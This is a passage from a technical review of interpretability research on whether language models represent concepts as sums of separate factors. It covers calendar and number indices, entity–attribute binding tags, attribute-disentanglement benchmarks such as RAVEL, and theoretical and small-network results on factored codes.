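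The circles could instead lie in separate planes. "Tuesday" and "February" would then share no index, even though each category has a clear order, and the variation around each circle would be an interaction between index and category. Because small tables are easy to fit, a two-way fit to days and months alone would still attribute half of this variation to a nonexistent shared index.

Most of the results on shape describe an index within one category, so they don't show whether different categories have the same index. Engels and colleagues changed days within questions about days. Štefánik and colleagues fitted separate probes to days and months, and each of Bassi and Tomar's tasks had its own variable. Gould and colleagues did move an index between categories, and the mixed results from the successor head are their most relevant evidence.

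Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, fitted a separate probe for rank to each of three lists in Qwen2.5-1.5B: digits, months and size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". At every layer, the three probe directions were nearly at right angles to one another, with cosines below 0.2. This is evidence against a single rank direction shared by all three lists.

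Singh's result is weaker evidence against a shared index in general. He trained each probe on only about a dozen words, and the activations had more than a thousand dimensions, so many different directions would have fitted equally well. The direction that reads a feature can also differ from the direction that writes it. Because each probe fitted a straight line, it could have missed a shared last digit, which returns to zero every ten steps. The evidence is also correlational, since Singh didn't change any activations to see what the model would do.

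### A shared sum in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, did make such changes, and found that months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers share an index. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around a circle of months.

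The evidence comes from interchange interventions on small subspaces of the last token's activation. Each subspace had up to 16 dimensions and was fitted to one task. The subspaces held the starting month and the number of months to add just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, and the result just after it. The pattern was nearly the same for every task, including plain addition.

Then they moved the result between tasks. When they put the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. For all three calendar and clock tasks, it worked at least 40 per cent of the time. They also did the reverse, putting the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt. The model never wrote a month, and in over 60 per cent of cases it wrote the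 expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100.

The reverse swap also shows that the model hasn't yet reduced the sum to a month. The answer is "March" whether the sum is 3 or 15, but the swap produced a different number for each sum. Even when Llama gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, the swap often showed that it had computed the right sum, in this case 30.

Using only addition problems, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for waves of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used the probes' directions to change the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. They had to amplify the waves tenfold, so these directions may be only part of what later layers use. They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's feed-forward neurons, that do much of the adding for all the tasks. Switching them off cut accuracy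 on addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

This agrees with the decimal digits that Gould and colleagues found, and it explains how an index can be shared when the circles are not. The month circle is present at the word "August" throughout the network. At the last token, where the addition takes place, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum had appeared. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the day at its own token in early layers. The circle seems to identify the starting day or month, which the model then converts to a number for the addition.

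The swaps come close to testing whether an activation is the sum of an index and a category. An index from arithmetic, combined with the category from a question about months, produced the right month. However, Feucht and colleagues moved only the index, so later layers could have read the category from the rest of the prompt instead of from the same activation. They also tested only one model and only questions that involve counting forwards.

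### A numerical frame shared by text and images

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a number keeps the same representation when the model reaches it by a different route. Google's Gemma4-12B-it can get 52 from 17 + 35 or from 91 − 39, and can read either problem as text or from a picture. The two operations and two formats give four conditions with the same possible answers.

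In each condition, they took the activation at the last token before the answer, in layer 43 of 48, and searched for a subspace whose contents could be swapped between two prompts to swap the answers. They chose 22 dimensions, the smallest size that kept at least 90 per cent of the effect of a 32-dimensional subspace in every condition. Swapping these 22 dimensions produced the complete expected answer in 69 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the condition.

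If the activation were the sum of a number vector and a condition vector, changing the number from 52 to 71 would shift it in the same way in every condition, and a subspace found in one condition would work in the others. Juan and colleagues scored each transfer on a scale where 0 per cent is the effect of a random subspace and 100 per cent is the effect of the subspace fitted to the new condition. Transfer averaged 77 per cent between addition and subtraction in the same medium, but only 53 per cent between text and images with the same operation.

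They then fitted one rotation and one scaling factor to map the changes in one condition onto those in another. On numbers left out of the fit, this raised recovery between text and images to 91 per cent. Rotation alone gave 72 per cent, while scaling alone and random rotations recovered almost nothing. An unrestricted linear map reached 96 per cent, so rotation and scaling together captured nearly everything a linear map could.

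A model in which all four conditions share one numerical frame has the form

activation(y, c) = s(c)·U(c)·u(y) + o(c)

Here u(y) is the vector for the number y in the common frame. For each condition c, U(c) is a rotation, s(c) a scaling factor and o(c) an offset. If the rotation and scale were the same in every condition, this would be the additive model, with the number and the condition as factors. But the representation changed only about 0.65 times as much between two numbers for images as for text. The representation therefore isn't a plain sum of factors, because the condition affects how the model represents each number as well as adding its own vector.

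A simpler explanation for the similarity is that the model is about to write the same digits in every condition. To test this, Juan and colleagues split each 22-dimensional subspace into nine dimensions that align with the output directions for the ten digits and thirteen that have no direct effect on which digit comes next. Removing the digit output directions reduced swap accuracy to below 1 per cent, while removing nine random directions left much of it intact.

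The other thirteen dimensions still encoded the number. When Juan and colleagues aligned the conditions and used these dimensions to identify a number left out of the alignment, they chose correctly from 20 candidates 75.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 38.3 per cent with random subspaces of the same size and 5.2 per cent, about chance, with shuffled labels. The result for random subspaces shows that information about the number is spread widely, but the thirteen dimensions held considerably more of it. The same pattern appeared when the model only had to repeat a number, so it doesn't depend on calculation.

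These dimensions affect what the model writes one step later. Gemma writes numbers digit by digit, so it has to keep the 7 of 57 available while it writes the 5. Juan and colleagues replaced one number's values in the thirteen dimensions with another's, for example those for 52 with those for 57. Across the pairs, the first digit stayed the same and the second changed to that of the substituted number in 77.6 per cent of cases.

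One of their experiments comes closer to testing whether factors add. They left one of the four conditions out of the fit, then predicted where its numbers would lie by adding one shift for the medium and another for the operation. This identified the right number 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for shuffled controls. Medium and operation therefore combine additively to a considerable extent, though the predictions were less accurate than when all four conditions were part of the fit. They repeated the main experiments in Ministral-3-14B and found the same division between the digit being written and the number held for later.

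Gemma has waves similar to Llama's but relies on them less. The eleven directions most closely aligned with the waves recovered 23 per cent of the full effect in Gemma, compared with 84 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Dates in different languages and formats

Juan and colleagues' frame covers whole numbers from 0 to 99, in prompts that the model answers correctly in both text and image form. Dates are less uniform. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions about dates and times in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, with several date formats and three calendars.

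Bhatia and colleagues trained linear probes to read the year, month and day from the activations, and measured how well each value fitted a straight line. They then compared this fit with the models' accuracy. Across the components of a date, a better fit went with higher accuracy in English and Chinese, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.75. The correlation was 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and 0.10 in Hausa. It was generally strongest for years, and less consistent for months and days. They suggest that models represent months and days less robustly than years, and in ways that depend more on the language and on cues such as month names and separators.

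Part of the difference may come from the probes. Months and days of the week repeat, and a straight line fits a circle poorly even if the model represents the circle precisely. Years keep increasing, so a straight line suits them better. Days of the month also start again, but not within the range from 1 to 31. A weak linear fit for months could therefore mean that the representation is poor or that it doesn't follow a straight line.

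Tokenization is a more basic problem for the index-plus-category account. Gould and colleagues studied single tokens, whose vectors could hold "tenth" and "month" together. Gemma 3's tokenizer keeps "October" whole in English but splits the Hausa "Oktoba" into three pieces, none of which names a month. The model has to assemble the month in later layers before the month can have an index. In Hausa, models that split dates more badly were much less accurate at date arithmetic (correlation −0.97), while the correlation in English was only −0.17.

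These correlations are across models that also differ in size and training data. Bhatia and colleagues didn't swap a month between languages or formats, so their results don't settle whether "Oktoba" and "October" eventually get the same index. The results show that success with English month names, or with numbers below 100, is not enough evidence of a common code for dates.

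## Entity plus attribute in stories and in stored facts

Text about people and places raises two questions about factoring. The first is how a model represents which attribute belongs to which entity in a passage, such as which of two characters lives in France. The second is whether facts learned in training, such as the country and the language of Paris, are stored separately enough that a researcher can change one without changing the others.

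### Tags that link an entity to its attribute

Suppose a passage places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model has to record that Bob goes with Thailand. Training can't supply this pairing, because it is arbitrary.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this with tags, which they call binding IDs. The model gives each pair in the passage an ID that doesn't depend on the words. It then adds one vector for that ID to the entity's activation and a matching vector to the attribute's. When a question mentions an entity, the model looks for the attribute with the matching tag. For the k-th pair, with entity e and attribute a,

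entity activation = f(e) + b(k)

attribute activation = g(a) + c(k)

Here f(e) and g(a) are the content, and b(k) and c(k) are the two halves of the tag. This is the additive model, with content and ID as the factors.

The tags work only because each token has its own activation. A single sum over the whole passage would not preserve which country belonged to Alice. A scheme that stores everything in one vector therefore needs another way to bind entities to attributes, such as multiplication.

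Feng and Steinhardt ran most of their tests on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. When they replaced the activation of one country with that of a country from another passage, the model gave the new answer for the person paired with that country and the old answer for the other person. Changing the model's position information so that the two people traded places made little difference. The link between person and country is therefore in the activations rather than the token positions.

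They then tested the tags directly. They averaged the activations of the second attribute over many passages and subtracted the average for the first attribute. The content averages out, which leaves the difference between the tags, c(1) − c(0). Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap the tags, so that the model links Alice to Thailand. The same procedure works for the two people. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct for the original passage.

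| Question about | No change | Attribute tags swapped | Entity tags swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 99 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Second person | 100 | 3 | 1 | 99 |

Accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's answer. The intervention therefore moved the tags rather than just damaging them, since a model that had lost track of the pairs would be right about half the time. Swapping both sides made the tags match again, and accuracy recovered as predicted. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

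A single average difference worked regardless of which names and countries were in the passage, as the additive model requires. The experiment shows that the shared part of the tag is enough to control the answer. But Feng and Steinhardt didn't measure the interaction residual, so the activation may also contain other information about the pair.

The tags also transferred between tasks. In passages with three pairs, where chance is 33 per cent, accuracy was 88 per cent with the task's own tags, 71 per cent with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 47 per cent with tags from a task with short biographies. The interventions generally worked better in larger models, except on one question-answering task, because the model used a different mechanism there.

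### A tag that records order

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that the tag largely encodes order of mention. The test passages put seven objects in seven boxes. One passage starts with coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the activations of the box names lined up in order of mention along one principal component.

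Dai and colleagues then moved the activation of "Z" along that direction. One step changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". The third step gave "map" again, and the fourth gave "string", skipping the coat in between. They suggest that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size can stay within a range or jump over one. Similarly, Feng and Steinhardt had found that the model guessed between two pairs when their tags were close together, while tags further apart worked even if they were new mixtures of the original ones.

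The tag is therefore another ordinal value, like the index that "February" shares with "second". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, also found an ordinal value in multiple-choice questions. They fitted a subspace to the position of the right answer among four options, rather than to the letter the model writes. At the best layer, swapping the subspace's contents between questions had the predicted result in 91 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

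Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used passages that give each person more than one attribute, such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm", followed by Jose's birthplace and current home. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found one direction for the order of the people and another for the order of the relations. Together these form a grid with people as rows and relations as columns, so Jose's current home is in the second row and second column. Shifting an activation by one column lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the answer for the next relation.

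Attributes that followed "hates being" and "dislikes being" were close together on the grid, so the columns reflect the relation's meaning as well as order. The grid's location in activation space also depended on the subject of the passage. Dai and colleagues could line up the grids for different subjects by adding a vector, which suggests that the representations of subject and index add. However, their formula defines a separate vector for each cell of the grid, and a plain sum would require the same vector for every cell.

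### When tags develop

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch to find out what makes them develop tags. Each prompt listed two pairs and then repeated one of the entities. For example, the answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The actual prompts used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so learning which tokens usually go together didn't help.

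Li and Webb estimated the tags by averaging the activations at the last token, once over prompts that asked about the first pair and once over prompts that asked about the second. They used half of the entities for this and tested the tags on the other half. Subtracting one tag and adding the other made the network give the other entity's attribute in every case. The test entities weren't included in the averages, though they weren't necessarily new to the network. The tag therefore doesn't depend on which entity carries it, as we would expect of a factor.

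The result depended on varied training data. The swap worked 23 per cent of the time with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and 44 per cent of the time when every token had appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. The network's design mattered much less, since a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, also reached 100 per cent when the data were varied.

A network can also answer correctly without an abstract tag. In a second task, Li and Webb's networks had to recognise whether three tokens followed the pattern ABA or ABB, then continue another sequence in the same way. When the network trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens first reached 95 per cent accuracy, swapping the vectors for the two patterns worked only 5 per cent of the time. The success rate rose sharply after much more training. Good performance on new examples therefore doesn't show that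 a network has separated the pattern from the tokens.

### Retrieval by content as well as order

A list of only two pairs is the easiest case for a tag based on order, because each pair is either first or last. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied lists of up to twenty groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found that the models also retrieve attributes in two other ways.

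They built pairs of passages for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. In one passage, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They then took the last token's activation from the second passage, just before the model retrieves the answer, and put it into the first.

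If that activation holds the queried group's place in the list, second, the model should answer "jam". If it holds the name "Ann", the model should look Ann up in the first passage and answer "ale". If it holds a pointer to the word "pie", the model should find that word and answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. "Positional" here refers to a group's place in the list, as in the ordering tag, not the location of its tokens.

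In a list of twenty groups, order almost entirely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The models relied more on the other two mechanisms there, and which one they used depended on word order, because a token can only draw on the tokens before it. In "Tim loves tea", the activation of "tea" can include information about Tim, so a model can find "tea" by searching for that information. "Tim" comes first, so its activation can't include anything about tea, and a question about who loves tea requires a pointer.

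Because the pointer is hard to tell apart from the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the swap with an answer, "cod", that didn't appear in the first passage. The model didn't write "cod", which suggests that the activation held a pointer whose target was missing from that passage. When they made the same swap one layer later, after retrieval, the model wrote "cod".

They combined the three mechanisms into one formula for the score of each group i:

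score(i) = w · N(i; p, σ²) + (lexical bonus if i = l) + (pointer bonus if i = r)

Here p, l and r are the groups that the three mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ is greater for groups in the middle of the list. Each of the two bonuses applies to a single group. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.95, compared with 0.44 for a model in which order alone picks exactly one group.

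The second figure understates the importance of order, since giving every group the same probability scored 0.50. Much of the problem comes from assuming that order is exact. The bell curve without either bonus scored about 0.76 on average, while both bonuses without the bell curve scored 0.67. The model therefore does use an order tag, but the tag is imprecise, and the model also searches by content.

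In longer lists, an attribute's activation must identify the entity that goes with the attribute, or the lexical mechanism couldn't work. This limits Feng and Steinhardt's proposal that, as far as questions about the passage are concerned, the activation contains only the attribute's content and its tag. The activation could still be a sum, with the entity's identity as a third term, but none of these experiments tested whether the three parts add.

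Later work looks for these signals inside attention, where a model compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each earlier one. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates one subspace of these vectors for order and another for the identity of the queried entity. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies passages that change a pairing partway through and identifies a group of attention heads in Gemma-9B that helps redirect retrieval to the new pair.

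### Changing one stored fact at a time

A language model learns in training that Paris is in France, so the text it is given doesn't need to include this fact. When the model reads "Paris", the activation at that token comes to encode the city's country, language, continent and other attributes. If this activation is a sum with one part per attribute, we should be able to replace the country part without changing the others.

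*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity. The entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The method has to find a feature for the attribute, usually a subspace or a set of latents. The benchmark then uses interchange interventions to replace, for example, the feature's value for Paris with its value for Tokyo. If the feature encodes only country, the model's output should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

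The disentanglement score is the average of two scores, cause and isolation. The cause score is the share of trials in which the target attribute changes to the new entity's value. The isolation score is the share in which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over all the other attributes. A method that changes nothing gets about 50, because its cause score is close to 0 and its isolation score is close to 100.

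These are the overall scores for Llama 2 7B, on entities and on prompts that the methods had not seen in training:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
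| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS adjusts a subspace until swapping its contents changes the target attribute. The multi-task version also trains the subspace so that the swap leaves the other attributes unchanged. The neuron masks use the same kind of training but can only select individual entries of the activation. All four methods were trained on the kind of swap that the benchmark measures. The sparse autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct activations, and Huang and colleagues then used a linear classifier to pick the relevant latents. Its low score is better evidence of what it finds without training on swaps than of whether the model's attributes are separate.

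The averages obscure a trade-off between changing one attribute and preserving the others. On new prompts, DAS changed a city's country in 89 per cent of trials but left the other attributes alone in only 18 per cent, while multi-task DAS scored about 71 on both measures. For language, DAS changed the attribute in 54 per cent of trials and had an isolation score of 28. Multi-task DAS had an isolation score of 90 but a cause score of only 20, so it preserved the other attributes largely by failing to change the language.

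The attributes were more separate in later layers. For the country subspace that multi-task DAS found, isolation rose from about 50 per cent at layer 8 to 80 per cent at layer 16.

### Later results for sparse autoencoders

Mueller and colleagues included the continent, country and language of cities in MIB. They used publicly available sparse autoencoders and selected latents with a mask trained on swaps, which was a fairer test of the autoencoders than selecting latents with a classifier, as RAVEL did. The figures below are the percentage of correct outcomes at the best layer, first for Gemma 2 2B and then for Llama 3.1 8B.

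| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 / 83 | 67 / 64 | 70 / 70 |
| Mask over neurons | 71 / 80 | 65 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
| Mask over SAE latents | 72 / 72 | 56 / 57 | 59 / 57 |
| Whole activation | 62 / 62 | 57 / 53 | 56 / 57 |

The latents did no better overall than the activation's own entries, and for country and language they were hardly better than swapping the whole activation. DAS did better on all three attributes, so the activations contain directions that separate the attributes more cleanly than the latents do.

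Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 autoencoders with seven designs and used RAVEL as one of eight tests. At the usual levels of sparsity, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features at the same time, did best on RAVEL, even though it reconstructed activations less accurately than some other designs.

The RAVEL scores were also higher when more than 400 latents could be active at once, although researchers typically allow 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a tight limit forces several concepts into one latent. If a single latent stands for "French city in France", no choice of latents can change the country without also changing the language.

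### Why some attributes stay entangled

Country and language were among the hardest pairs to separate in RAVEL, for all five of the supervised methods. Part of the reason is that they rarely vary independently. Suppose that every French-speaking city in the data is in France and every Japanese-speaking city is in Japan. The additive model gives

v(Paris) = μ + country(France) + language(French) + …

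If the cities in France were exactly the French-speaking cities, we could add any vector to country(France) and subtract it from language(French) without changing any city's activation, so the data would determine only the sum of the two effects. Cities such as Montreal, which is French-speaking but outside France, let us separate the two effects, but there are far fewer such cities than a full table of countries and languages would contain.

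Stories don't have this problem, because any name can go with any country. Li and Webb's results suggest that this difference also matters during training, since their networks formed weaker tags when a token's identity already indicated its role. A model that almost always sees two attributes change together gains less from storing them separately.

Even attributes that are stored separately could fail the isolation test. If a model infers a city's language from its country, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese. Huang and colleagues call such changes ripple effects and say they seem unavoidable for the entangled pairs. A low isolation score therefore doesn't show whether the two attributes share a direction or a later layer infers one from the other.

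Two attributes can also be entangled even when the isolation score is high. Cities in RAVEL have six attributes. If changing a city's country always changed its language but never affected the other four attributes, the isolation score would still be 80.

Correlation between attributes doesn't explain all the results. A city's country determines its continent, yet multi-task DAS could largely separate the two. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, but they were as hard to separate as country and language. Huang and colleagues chose latitude and longitude because both have the same kind of answer, a number. This similarity may be why they interfere with each other, although the benchmark doesn't test that explanation.

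Verbs are a more extreme case. On new verbs, DAS changed the past tense in 92 per cent of trials, but its isolation score was only 12. Multi-task DAS raised isolation to 88 but changed the past tense in only about 1 per cent of trials. To pass the test, a model would have to give "ran" as the past tense of "walk" while still giving "walks" as its third-person form. Both forms depend on which verb it is, so the activation may have no separate part for the past tense for a method to find.

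## Why next-word prediction might produce separate factors

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token well, so it doesn't directly require factors. But Li and Webb's networks formed more abstract tags when entities and attributes varied freely, which suggests that the statistics of the training data affect whether factors form. Several mathematical results make this link precise. Most of the accompanying experiments use small networks, artificial data or vision models, so they help explain why a language model might form factors but are weaker evidence that it does.

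### Independent factors and additive vectors

A language model has one output vector for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it takes the final activation u, computes its dot product with each output vector v(y), and makes the probability of y proportional to exp(u · v(y)). The ratio of two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their output vectors:

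log [p(king) / p(queen)] = u · (v(king) − v(queen))

Suppose the next word is one of four, and the model gives them these probabilities:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Royal | king, 0.12 | queen, 0.08 |
| Not royal | man, 0.48 | woman, 0.32 |

Gender and royalty are independent here, because the word is male with probability 0.6 whether or not it is royal. "King" is 1.5 times as likely as "queen", and "man" is 1.5 times as likely as "woman". The two differences in output vectors must then have the same dot product with u, so

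u · (v(king) − v(queen) − v(man) + v(woman)) = 0

The vector in brackets is four times the interaction residual for "king". If the factors are independent after a single text, this residual is orthogonal to that text's activation. If they are independent after every text, and the activations span the whole space, the residual is orthogonal to every vector and must be zero. The four output vectors then form an exact parallelogram. Conversely, a zero residual makes the two ratios equal after every text.

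Trager and colleagues proved this equivalence for any number of factors and values in models that match images with captions. Their "ideal words" add up to the exact caption vectors if and only if the factors are conditionally independent given any image. The factors can still be correlated overall. In a language model, for example, royal words could be mostly male across the corpus, as long as gender and royalty are independent given the preceding text.

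Some texts break even this condition. Suppose a fairy tale has two characters, a queen and a woodcutter, and the next word refers to one of them. The model might give "queen" and "man" a probability of 0.48 each, and "king" and "woman" 0.02 each. "Queen" is then 24 times as likely as "king", while "man" is 24 times as likely as "woman". The dot product in the equation above is about −6.4 instead of zero, so no additive set of output vectors can produce these probabilities.

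An additive approximation can still be useful when the factors are dependent. Trager and colleagues proved that the approximation gives the same top answer as the original vectors if the most likely value of each factor doesn't depend on the values of the others. The fairy tale doesn't meet this condition either, because the more likely gender depends on whether the word is royal.

They tested the approximation on CLIP, an OpenAI model for images and captions, by asking it to label pictures with an attribute and an object. Replacing 28,175 caption vectors with 360 ideal words raised accuracy from 7.7 to 11.5 per cent on one dataset. On another, accuracy fell from 12.4 to 10.8 per cent. CLIP did badly at the task either way, but removing the interactions reduced its accuracy little at most. An image generator also produced green-coloured houses from the ideal words for "green" and "house",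 which it did not reliably do from the ordinary phrase "green house".

### From captions to next-token prediction

*Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) extended the equivalence to factors of the preceding text. Suppose one clue in a text triples the odds of "tea" over "coffee", whatever the other clues are, and a second clue doubles them. Together they multiply the odds by six, and the logarithms of the two effects add. If clues combine like this for every pair of next tokens, the final activation must be a sum of separate contributions from the clues, at least along the directions that affect the output.

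The theorem also covers partial independence. If two of three factors are independent given the third, the interaction between those two disappears, but each can still interact with the third. The vectors form parallelograms for any fixed value of the third factor, and the shape of these parallelograms can change with that value.

Trager and colleagues tested the prediction in a small experiment. They trained a transformer to predict a number from two input numbers, each between 1 and 10, using data in which the two inputs contributed independently. The final activations were roughly additive even before training, because each factor was a separate token. When they shuffled the pairs so that the factors no longer matched the tokens, the activations weren't additive at first but became so during training. When the data had no independent factors, the activations started out additive but lost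 that structure during training.

An untrained transformer can therefore look factored if each factor has its own token, as in "green house". "February" is a more informative case because it is a single token, with no separate tokens for "second" and "month".

Both papers describe the vectors just before the output step, in a model whose probabilities already have the required independence. They don't show that training will produce such a model, or that its earlier layers will be additive. Most of the experiments on calendar words, binding and stored facts concern those earlier layers.

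### How many dimensions a factored code saves

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studies what a network must remember about the text so far. It treats text as the output of several hidden processes that run in parallel. Each process has a state that cannot be observed directly but affects which symbols the process produces. The best way to predict the next token is to track the probability of each hidden state and update it after every token.

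Tracking the probabilities of a process's three states takes two dimensions, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Two such processes have nine combinations of states. A joint code tracks the probability of every combination and needs eight dimensions, while a factored code tracks each process separately and needs four. For N processes with three states each, the joint code needs 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions, and the factored code needs 2N.

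| Number of processes | Joint code | Factored code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |

The factored code is a sum with one term for each process's probabilities. The joint code contains products of those probabilities, so it has interactions between processes.

The factored code loses no information if each new token updates the probabilities for each process separately. The probability of any combination of states is then the product of the separate probabilities, which the network can compute when needed. Otherwise, the factored code discards information. Suppose two switches are either both on or both off, with equal probability. Each switch has a 0.5 probability of being on, so the factored code stores 0.5 and 0.5, the same numbers it would store for two independent switches.

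Shai and colleagues propose the factored world hypothesis, which is that transformers tend to learn factored codes even when a code with more dimensions would represent the data more faithfully. In a factored code, each factor has its own subspace, at right angles to the others.

### An experiment with five hidden processes

To test the hypothesis, they trained small transformers on data from five processes. Three had three hidden states and produced one of three symbols at each step. The other two produced one of four symbols and had no finite set of states but, as with the first three, two numbers were enough to describe what the past revealed about each. Each combination of five symbols, one from each process, was a single token, so there were 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, plus one to mark the start of a sequence. Each transformer received only arbitrary token numbers, so it had to discover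 the five processes from the order in which tokens appeared.

A linear map from the trained network's activations recovered the probabilities for all five processes. This doesn't show which of the two codes the network uses, because a joint code contains the same information. But the joint code varies in 242 dimensions and the factored code in 10. Because the joint code varies more in some dimensions than in others, 135 dimensions would capture 95 per cent of its variation.

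Before training, the network's activations needed about 100 dimensions to reach 95 per cent. During training the number dropped sharply and settled at 11. The main network's 120 dimensions were too few for the whole joint code, but a network with 480 gave similar results, so lack of space wasn't the reason for factoring.

Shai and colleagues then checked whether the factors occupied separate subspaces. They varied the symbols of one process while keeping the other four fixed, and found the directions in which the activations changed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12 dimensions, so they shared few directions. Subspaces that share no directions still may not be at right angles, so the researchers used a separate measure of overlap to check the angles. This overlap fell markedly during training for all ten pairs of processes, but only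 for the two main directions of each process, as the theory predicts.

The factors were already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that the network assigns to tokens before its first layer. After training, the embeddings had about 12 significant dimensions. An additive code needs 12, two for each process with three symbols and three for each process with four.

Part of the result follows from the output step. When the processes are independent, the log-probability of a token is a sum of five terms, one per symbol, and 12 dimensions in the last layer are enough for perfect prediction. The main measurements came from the last layer, where the equivalence of Trager and colleagues already gives a reason to expect a compact code. But that equivalence doesn't explain why the network removed the other variation present before training, since extra dimensions could have remained without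 affecting the output.

A harder version linked the five processes in a chain, so that the symbols of earlier processes affected later ones. The log-probability of a token then no longer splits into one independent term per symbol. Once the token is known, however, the network can update each process separately, so a factored code still loses no information. The activations again collapsed to 10 dimensions. Factors can therefore have separate representations even when they influence one another.

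### What happens when the factors are dependent

Shai and colleagues also tested data for which a factored code loses information. They replaced some tokens with random ones, without marking which. If a token contains a symbol that is very unlikely for one process, the token is probably a random replacement, so its other four symbols are less reliable too. Evidence about one process therefore changes what the network should infer about the other processes.

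The share of random tokens ranged from 0.1 to 50 per cent. At every noise level, the activations first shrank to roughly 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5 per cent random tokens, the network then stayed close to the factored code for the rest of training. With 10 per cent or more, it gradually used more dimensions as it learned the dependencies between processes. Even at the highest noise levels, the final spread of variation looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

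They interpret this as a bias towards factoring, because the networks learned a factored code first and moved away from it only when further training favoured something else. The same order could also result from a more general bias, because networks often learn whatever reduces their errors most before they learn smaller corrections, and here the separate processes account for much of what is predictable. A preference for few dimensions would look the same as a preference for factors. Testing networks on data in which the most useful information lies in a combination of processes, rather than in any single one, would help to distinguish these explanations.

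Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time, gave less clear results. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions used about 10 of them, and one with 64 used about 16. One with 256 dimensions had enough space for the joint code but was still closer to the factored code. An LSTM spread its variation more widely than the simple network even at 32 dimensions. The tendency to factor isn't unique to transformers, though it was strongest in them.

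The networks in these experiments had at most four layers, and the researchers knew how many factors there were and could vary each on its own. With ordinary text, researchers don't know the number of factors and can't vary each one separately. Many of the factors in text, such as a city's country and language, are also far more dependent on each other than a small amount of noise would make them.

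Shai and colleagues argue that large models should be under even greater pressure to factor, because a joint code for everything they know would not fit in any activation. That limit rules out a complete joint code, but a model could still use a mostly additive code with some extra dimensions for the interactions that matter most. Houghton and colleagues' mostly additive results for words and grammatical classes suggest such a compromise.

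### What new combinations require

Another argument for factors is based on generalisation rather than compression. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what properties a representation must have for a classifier trained on a few combinations to work on all the others.

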